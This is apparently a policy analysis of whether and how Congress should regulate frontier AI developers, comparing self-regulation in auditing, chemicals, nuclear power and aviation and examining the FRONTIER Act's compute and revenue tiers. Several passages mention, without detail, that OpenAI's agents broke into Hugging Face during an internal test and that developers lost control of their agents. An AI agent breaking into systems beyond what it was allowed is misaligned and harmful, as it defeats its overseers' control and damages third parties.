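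They contrast cars with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, but researchers still disagree about which harms social media feeds cause, so companies pay little for causing them. Frontier AI could cause both kinds of harm. Investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they might never learn how much a chatbot helped someone make a weapon if that person also used a library and a search engine. The externality argument is strongest where nobody can trace the harm, because then neither customers nor courts will make the developer pay.

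Competition also discourages companies from testing for longer. Suppose two companies would each like to spend three more months testing a model, provided the other does the same. A company that waits alone loses customers and researchers to its rival, and if the rival waits, the company gains by releasing early. Each therefore releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. The companies cannot easily solve this by private agreement, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust case. A law that binds all of them would remove the advantage of releasing first, at least among American companies.

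Two pauses that no law required weaken this argument a little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training, and Anthropic paused general releases in November. Competition evidently leaves some room for caution. But each company chose the length of its own pause, and neither had any assurance that its rivals would pause too.

### What outsiders cannot see

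A buyer cannot inspect a model for dangerous abilities, and Congress can do little better. Technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up", according to CNAS (2025), a national security think tank. Companies also use models internally before the public sees them. No federal agency had advance visibility into the July break-in, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

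This argument is hard to dispute, but its conclusion is narrow. If the problem is that outsiders lack information, the direct remedy is to make companies disclose it. The case for having the government approve each model also depends on the premise that officials with that information would make better release decisions than the companies do.

The argument about federal expertise is more ambitious. Bullock sets it out in five steps:

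1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within the next ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country should expect to need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise and money than the states, and it is the only body that can realistically take on complex national security projects.
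4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. The government should therefore start building it now, and aggressively.

The first step requires only a possibility, so someone who puts the chance at one in ten can accept it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and the evidence for that step is good. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that private pay for AI specialists can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that federal hiring is slow. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, its US counterpart. An agency also has to set up secure testing and learn to handle trade secrets, and it can't practice either until it has some models and secrets to work with.

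The conclusion supports preparation but not strict control. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term. They favor reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protections, better hiring and a larger CAISI. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They are much less cautious about public spending, which they would support even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, given what they think is at stake.

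Libertarians reply that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. In a July article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise it won't. His essay with Winter leaves broader emergency powers off its list because they could be abused. It cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

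But Congress cannot prevent such abuse by doing nothing, because the president already has some of these powers. Bullock notes that when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models out of public access in June, it used authorities not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the market-oriented American Action Forum, uses the same episode to argue that executive orders and voluntary guidance are proving insufficient. A statute could give officials more power than they have now, but it could also require them to state their reasons and let a company appeal.

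### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation creates categories and may freeze them too soon. For example, under a rule that divides decisions into "automated" and "not automated", a company gets no credit for newer forms of human supervision that fall in between. Winter and Bullock give the clearer example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system, which was among the best of its day.

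Congress is slow to correct such errors. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that it passed into law in 2023. They would let an agency write and update the definitions, though this would somewhat reduce democratic control. The July FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by letting the agency raise the computation threshold but not lower it.

Rules can also favor the largest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to licensing and to bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of those products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The objection is weak against a reporting duty that applies only to companies spending a billion dollars on AI.

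*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) makes the strongest case that restraint would be harmful and futile. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former Energy Department official, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium, but from outside, a data center training a dangerous model resembles one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. He expects countries to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and break the others, so strict rules would bind democracies and leave their rivals free. He calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Restraint would also mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and he doubts that any administration could keep that up for long.

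Koonin's argument is convincing against any claim that Congress could control AI worldwide, but weaker against domestic safety rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an American company's own test, and competition from China is no reason to isolate such tests badly. Some safety work may also help a country compete. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that leadership in AI depends on better testing and security as well as faster models. Koonin himself would require US developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to give a designated government body access to those records.

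Others think existing law is enough. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation" would, as Winter and Bullock describe it, limit government to enforcing current laws and helping industry set voluntary standards. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. They also think the best defenses against misuse lie outside the model, in email filters, better-secured software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Those defenses deserve funding in any case. But while a hospital regulator can supervise AI in a hospital, no comparable regulator covers a developer's internal tests. Winter and Bullock doubt that anyone would apply the permissionless approach to a technology as militarily important as nuclear weapons. They suspect its supporters tacitly assume AI will never become that powerful.

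In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention and argue that the more of them a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The first is that it restricts conduct because of harm that officials anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. The second is that it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse. The third is that it bypasses normal lawmaking.

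By this test, the June order against Anthropic had all three, and a licensing statute would have the first two. An incident-reporting statute would have almost none, since it applies after an incident, to the company whose model was involved. Koonin, Winter and Bullock, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about a great deal, but all support some mandatory transparency. The serious dispute is over whether the government should be able to stop a model before it does any harm.

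### The dilemma of evidence

A legislature that regulates a new technology early has little evidence about what the technology will do. If it waits for proof, it may not act until the technology has already caused harm and companies and customers have come to depend on it. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because the technology can change a great deal in the time it takes to pass a bill.

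An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose Congress can either pass a strict testing and approval law now or wait five years to see what happens.

- The strict law costs $20 billion over that period, in compliance and delayed benefits.
- Without the law, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion.
- The law cuts that chance in half.

If Congress acts now, the expected cost is $45 billion, made up of $20 billion for the law and $25 billion for the remaining risk (2.5% of $1 trillion). If Congress waits and gets no warning, it avoids the cost of the law but the full risk remains, and the expected cost is $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion), which is $5 billion more than acting now.

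Waiting can be the better choice if it brings information. Suppose that half of all catastrophes would follow a smaller accident, early enough for Congress to pass the same law with the same effect. If Congress waits, the chance of catastrophe then falls to 3.75% and the expected cost falls to $38 billion, which includes the small chance of paying for the law later. Waiting is now cheaper than legislating immediately, as it is whenever the chance of a timely warning is above about 21%.

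Congress could also pass a reporting law now and keep the strict law in reserve. Suppose reporting costs half a billion dollars and prevents nothing directly, but raises the chance of a timely warning from one half to three quarters.

| Choice (all numbers invented) | Expected cost of rules | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law now | $20 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |
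| Wait, with no timely warning | $0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Wait, with a timely warning half the time | $0.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $38 billion |
| Reporting law now, strict law after a warning | $1.25 billion | $31.25 billion | $32.5 billion |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so forecasts are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain, since a licensing law could increase the danger by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that small changes in the estimates can decide the result. In the example, lowering the chance of catastrophe from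 5% to 3% gives waiting the lower expected loss even without a warning.

Their own remedy is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no damage, even if the policies' assumptions are wrong. The reporting law nearly meets that standard. With the original numbers, it pays for itself if it raises the chance of a timely warning by slightly more than two percentage points. The strict law depends much more on guesses about how large the danger is and how well the law would work.

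A warning helps only if Congress acts on it in time. The Hugging Face break-in showed in July that a developer could lose control of its agents during a test, but by early December Congress had passed no frontier safety law in response. Those who want to wait for better evidence need some reason to think Congress will respond faster to the next warning.

### Self-regulation under threat of law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of when companies restrain themselves without a law. In the model, consumers can campaign for regulation, but organizing and lobbying take money and effort. A company can prevent the campaign by improving its conduct until a law would add too little benefit to justify one. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and would cost them 4 to win. If the company voluntarily provides restraint worth slightly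 more than 6, a law would add less than 4, so consumers have no reason to campaign. The company avoids a stricter law, and consumers get most of its benefit without paying for a campaign. Under certain conditions, both sides are better off.

The economists tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat had grown. The measure is imperfect because conservationists can also boycott a company. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary restraint, including avoiding boycotts, avoiding lawsuits and reducing the number of inspections.

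Recent events in AI fit the theory. Four leading developers weakened or dropped their pause pledges while the White House was mostly fighting AI regulation. They signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, when several Senate bills were circulating. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that developers will probably join the government's voluntary review program "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". These are only a handful of events, and competition among the companies also intensified over the same period, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

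Under this theory, self-regulation fails when companies offer consumers less than a law would give them after the cost of getting it passed. A company's self-interest does not by itself show failure, and neither does the fact that its promises stopped a bill. Self-regulation can fail because the threat of a law is not credible, or because consumers cannot tell how much restraint they are getting, which is a serious problem when the company holds the evidence.

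A government may also accept a voluntary agreement because it is too weak to get anything better. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes a model in which officials use such agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. An accord like the Joint Commitment could therefore mean either that the companies feared Congress or that they had little reason to.

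### Persuasion first, then penalties

Responsive regulation gives the state a more active part. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) combines persuasion with sanctions arranged in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license only if milder steps fail, and moves back down when the company cooperates. A company that knows severe penalties are available has more reason to cooperate early, even if the regulator rarely uses them. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls such regulators "Benign Big Guns" and adds that they also need a range of lesser sanctions.

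For frontier AI, the federal government has the bottom and top of this pyramid and very little in between. It can ask a company to sign an accord, or it can use export controls to force a model off the market. But no federal fine applies specifically to a developer that reports an incident two months late. State laws fill some of this gap.

*Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite 2007) supports escalating when a company makes no "genuine effort" to meet the required standard. This test lets a regulator judge each company separately. Anthropic and xAI have both published safety frameworks, but Bullock describes xAI's as a barebones document that satisfies California's law in cursory terms. A responsive regulator would tell xAI what was missing, give it time to improve, and penalize it if it did not. The regulator could take no action against a company with a fuller framework.

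Escalating only after a failure works well when failures are small and frequent, but badly if the first serious one kills thousands of people, because the regulator then acts too late to prevent those deaths. Congress could adapt the approach by setting the triggers for escalation well below catastrophe, at late reports, missed tests or poor security. Companies can still write many of the rules, but the government needs inspectors with the expertise to detect these smaller failures.

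### When the companies ask for rules

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other frontier AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask the government to slow it immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

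Members of Congress cited the statement within weeks, by which time it had more than 1,300 signatures. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) used it to call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in direct response. Their bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. It would also let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures, including estimates of how much work the systems complete without human review. The bill would give the government better information but no power to slow AI development.

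OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had already said in June that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". This is awkward for anyone who thinks self-regulation is enough, since one of the companies regulating itself disagrees.

Companies that support regulation may also have commercial reasons to do so. Innes and Sam note that a company may restrain itself to encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. A large developer that already has a testing team can afford a testing requirement more easily than a newcomer can. A company may also support a weak federal law to prevent a stronger one or to override state laws. These motives don't make a rule bad, and opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the critics of California's 2024 bill included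 self-interested companies as well as independent scholars. Mandatory rules also have some support outside the industry. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, jointly called for mandatory safety audits in May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Legislators can learn more from the terms a company proposes than from its motives. The Institute for Security and Technology compared two company proposals from June. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release. Anthropic's plan, modeled on aviation safety, would have let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models.

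## What happened when Congress replaced self-regulation in other industries

Auditors, chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and aircraft manufacturers have all policed themselves to some degree, and Congress intervened after a disaster in each industry. It replaced self-regulation with a public inspector only in auditing. For chemicals, it added disclosure and accident rules, and for aircraft, it tightened the existing system of delegating safety certification work to manufacturers. The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body alongside the existing federal regulator.

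These cases are useful for comparing what failed with what worked, but they can't show how often self-regulation fails, because Congress has little reason to investigate an industry that polices itself well.

### Auditing

A company that sells shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. The company pays the firm, so the firm has a reason not to offend the company. The American profession regulated itself for more than 50 years, according to Tanyi and Litt in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. Its main check was peer review, in which accounting firms examined one another's work.

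The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The following June, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, with only three members voting against the final version. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board must publish a report on each inspection, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

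*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examined whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections of auditors began. A company's share price moves when its reported profits differ from analysts' forecasts, and it should move further if investors believe the figures. The study compared American companies, whose auditors came under inspection in 2003 and 2004, with foreign companies on the same exchanges whose auditors were not yet inspected. The price response to a given surprise rose by almost 20% for the American companies relative to the foreign ones.

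Sarbanes-Oxley made many other changes at the same time, so the researchers also studied small auditors, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. Share prices began to respond more strongly after a company's own auditor had been inspected, which suggests that inspection, rather than the rest of the law, was responsible. But greater trust among investors does not show that accounts became more accurate, and the study did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the board.

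The evidence on whether inspections improved audits is mixed. Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011), in *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality*, found that abnormal accounting adjustments, a common sign that managers are making profits look better than they are, fell after each of the first two inspections. Tanyi and Litt found that firms the board inspected every year did better audits but also charged higher fees. But *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that academic studies generally find little evidence of improvement in American audits.

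*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* offers the most direct comparison with self-regulation. It found that the board's inspection reports could be used to distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that the opinions issued under peer review, the self-regulatory system, could be used the same way.

The board is now weaker. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins* describes a letter in which six former members had defended the board, crediting its inspections with a fall in corrected financial statements since 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, as CFO Dive reported.

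In August 2026 the board reported that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% in each of the two years before that. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient but concedes that this is speculation. Outsiders have trouble checking because the law keeps the inspection process secret.

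The Joint Commitment asks frontier developers to hire their own safety auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that troubled financial auditing. But financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against, and investors often learn of their mistakes when a company corrects its published figures. AI auditors have no comparable rules, and if they miss a dangerous ability in a model, nobody may notice until someone uses it.

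### Chemicals

In December 1984, a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, the industry's best-known system of self-regulation, and required its roughly 180 member companies to join.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices. A company had to have certain programs and specialist staff, but it set its own targets, so it could meet a requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year. A board member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the program, called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled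 a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Congress had already acted by then. In 1986 it passed a law that made plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* traces that law to Bhopal. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require federal rules on preventing chemical accidents.

King and Lenox used the reports to test Responsible Care. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, and compared them with what a plant of its size and type would normally release. Companies in the program started out dirtier than their peers and improved no faster than nonmembers. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies.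 The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and it was the nonmembers whose improvement sped up after 1990.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later and more critical study, followed plants through 2001 and corrected for the kinds of companies that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

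Responsible Care appears to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates of the reduction at members' plants range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

The industry answered its critics by adding outside checks. It told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, every member also needed third-party certification. A certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without establishing that the company pollutes less. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*,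 found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it did not significantly reduce accidents either.

The Joint Commitment has the same weakness as the original codes, since it sets no level of safety that models must reach. Six companies are easier to watch than 180, but frontier AI has no equivalent of the federal record of chemical releases, so an outsider could not repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers.

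### Nuclear power

Self-regulation seems to have worked in nuclear power. The companies that ran American reactors already needed licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) depicts their safety practices in the 1970s as appalling. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Industry leaders responded within six months by organizing what became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It evaluates plants, trains staff, analyzes problems and helps plants fix them, as the former nuclear executive Wallace (2011) explains in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. Every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends two weeks watching how each plant runs, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

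Congress did not create the institute. The main congressional committees on nuclear safety held their first joint hearing to examine the findings of a presidential commission, according to the U.S. Congress transcript. The Three Mile Island accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, until a Republican Congress began to push back in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

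Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and credits the institute with transforming the industry. Interviews can show in detail how managers changed their behavior, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the change. Researchers can't compare members with nonmembers because the institute inspects every American plant, and the government was tightening its own rules over the same period.

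People also disagree about how much the NRC mattered. King and Lenox give it more weight than Devanney does, and they have the better evidence. Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power, credits the institute and dismisses the NRC's inspectors as paperwork pushers. But the institute twice passed its findings to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Plant owners therefore knew that ignoring the institute could get their plants shut down.

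Nuclear plant owners also had good reason to worry about safety at one another's plants. Wallace counts 100 new plants canceled after Three Mile Island and no new license for 32 years. Under the industry's insurance system, each owner helps pay for an accident at another's plant.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies hold most of the expertise and one terrible accident could bring restrictions on all of them. The main difference is that government regulation shielded many utilities from competition, which made it easier for them to share expertise. Reliabilityweb describes an Exelon employee who spent a week advising the staff of a plant owned by Entergy, a competing power company. OpenAI would find it much harder to lend an engineer to Anthropic, because the two sell similar products to the same customers and each wants to keep its methods secret.

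### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers. It delegates part of this work to the manufacturers' own employees. Congress encouraged this practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need far more staff to check everything itself. But delegation also meant that Boeing paid people who judged its designs on the government's behalf.

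Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software forced the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other things, that the company had unduly pressured employees doing the agency's work, HSToday reported.

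An outside panel nonetheless defended delegation, saying it had helped make American aviation so safe, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but required the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work. The law also protected whistleblowers, set penalties for interfering with these employees, and authorized more than $75 million for the FAA's technical staff, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. In 2022 the FAA told manufacturers to investigate and report all allegations of interference, and it guaranteed that the employees could contact FAA officials directly, according to the agency's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

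Nobody has a good measure of what the law achieved. The Senate Commerce Committee puts the worldwide death rate at 12.2 per billion passengers in the safest year on record before the crashes, and when accidents are that rare, a few safe years prove very little. The head of the FAA told House lawmakers that he had "reset the relationship with Boeing", FLYING reported. Then, in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it. That was a manufacturing failure, so it doesn't test the new approval process, but Boeing's safety problems clearly continued after the reform.

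Any AI regulator would depend on company expertise at least as much as the FAA does. Evaluators working inside a developer would face the same pressures as Boeing's employees, and the 2020 protections would suit them well. The FAA has decades of engineering standards and oversees products that change slowly, advantages an AI regulator would lack at first. An airliner's basic design may stay in service for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

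### Social media

Lawmakers usually cite social media as an example of the harm Congress can do by not acting. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a 2023 hearing on AI, quoted in Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Senator Maria Cantwell has made the same argument, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but never got a House vote, according to Wake Up To Politics' *Congress never regulated social media*. Courts acted before Congress did. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman who blamed them for her addiction. Senator Josh Hawley hoped the verdict would be a "wake-up call to Congress", according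 to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). The episode is strong evidence that Congress can fail to act even when senators overwhelmingly agree, but weaker evidence of how much harm the delay caused, because nobody knows how well an earlier law would have worked.

### What separated success from failure

Regulation worked better where inspectors could see what a company was doing and someone could punish it for what the inspectors found. Either power alone seems to have achieved much less.

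| System | Who inspected | Penalty for poor work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing before 2002 | Other audit firms | Weak | No evidence that reviews identified bad auditors |
| Auditing after 2002 | A public board | Fines or a ban | More trust from investors; mixed evidence on audit quality |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The companies themselves | None used | Emissions fell no faster than at nonmembers |
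| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Weak | No discernible further effect |
| Nuclear power after 1979 | INPO and the NRC | NRC could order a shutdown | Large apparent improvement, hard to measure |
| Aircraft before 2020 | FAA, relying partly on Boeing employees | FAA could refuse approval | Approval of a flawed design |

Six systems in four industries are too few to prove a general rule, but King reached a similar view from a wider set of programs. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programs rely on clear and impartial checks, together with pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. By this standard, the Joint Commitment most resembles Responsible Care after 2005, since both have outside auditors and no penalty.

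Inspectors also need a legal right of access. Chinese authorities impeded the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms in China and Hong Kong from 2007, according to the SEC Historical Society. The board gained full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the firms' clients from American stock exchanges. For frontier AI, inspectors would need access to unreleased models and internal tests, since that is where OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of their agents in 2026.

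Shared exposure to one company's accident helped self-regulation in nuclear power but not in chemicals. Bhopal damaged every chemical company's reputation, but a company could protect its own by joining Responsible Care without polluting less. A nuclear plant owner stood to lose money and possibly its license. AI developers are somewhere in between. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI, and OpenAI's rivals could hope to gain customers. A catastrophe would probably hurt them all, but that gives them little reason to correct one another's smaller failures.

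Disasters led Congress to pass new laws, though not always quickly. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, the chemical reporting law 22 months after Bhopal, and the aircraft law 21 months after the second crash. Five months without an AI safety law after the Hugging Face break-in is therefore not unusually long. But the earlier laws all came only after people had lost their lives or their savings.

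Political support can also fade once a law is in place. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expanded its chemical accident rules in 2017, cut them back in 2019 and expanded them again in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would cut them again and drop or phase out mandatory third-party audits. The agency estimates that the audit change would save industry between $1.9 million and $7.5 million a year. The EPA based all these changes on the same section of the Clean Air Act, so none needed a new vote in Congress.

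## Which developers and models a law would cover

Congress could easily define which firms the audit board would inspect, because a firm that audits a public company signs the accounts. Frontier developers have no such marker, so most AI bills identify them by the computing power used in training and the size of the company.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, first defines a frontier model, using a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the weights the model learns) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. But the bill also counts later training. If the developer uses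 another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. Its revenue and spending then determine its tier.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
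|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. A company must pass both the spending and revenue tests to move up, so one that spends $12 billion and has $40 million in revenue stays in the lowest tier. If its revenue grew to $4.9 billion, it would move up to the large tier but not the very large tier. The company recalculates both totals on the first day of each month, and it can't lower its spending total by spreading a cost over several years in its accounts.

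The totals include affiliated companies, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting error.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The earlier Great American AI Act draft had two tiers and measured a company's size by revenue alone, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without facing any requirements. The FRONTIER Act would at least subject such a laboratory to transparency and incident-reporting requirements.

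California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The SAFE AI Act would apply to a model before its developer uses it internally, while the MONITOR Act would apply only at release. Any numerical thresholds in those two bills could still change.

### Claude models below the line

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This contradicts the assumption behind a threshold of 10^26 operations, that the most capable models need at least that much computation.

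The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue and spending almost certainly make it a very large one.

If such a company released a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the July bill would still cover the company, but few of its requirements would apply to the new model.

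| Duty or power in the July bill | Does it still apply to the company? | Does it reach the smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes | No |
| Safety framework | Yes | Only if the company chooses to include it |
| Yearly audit | Yes | Only if the framework includes it |
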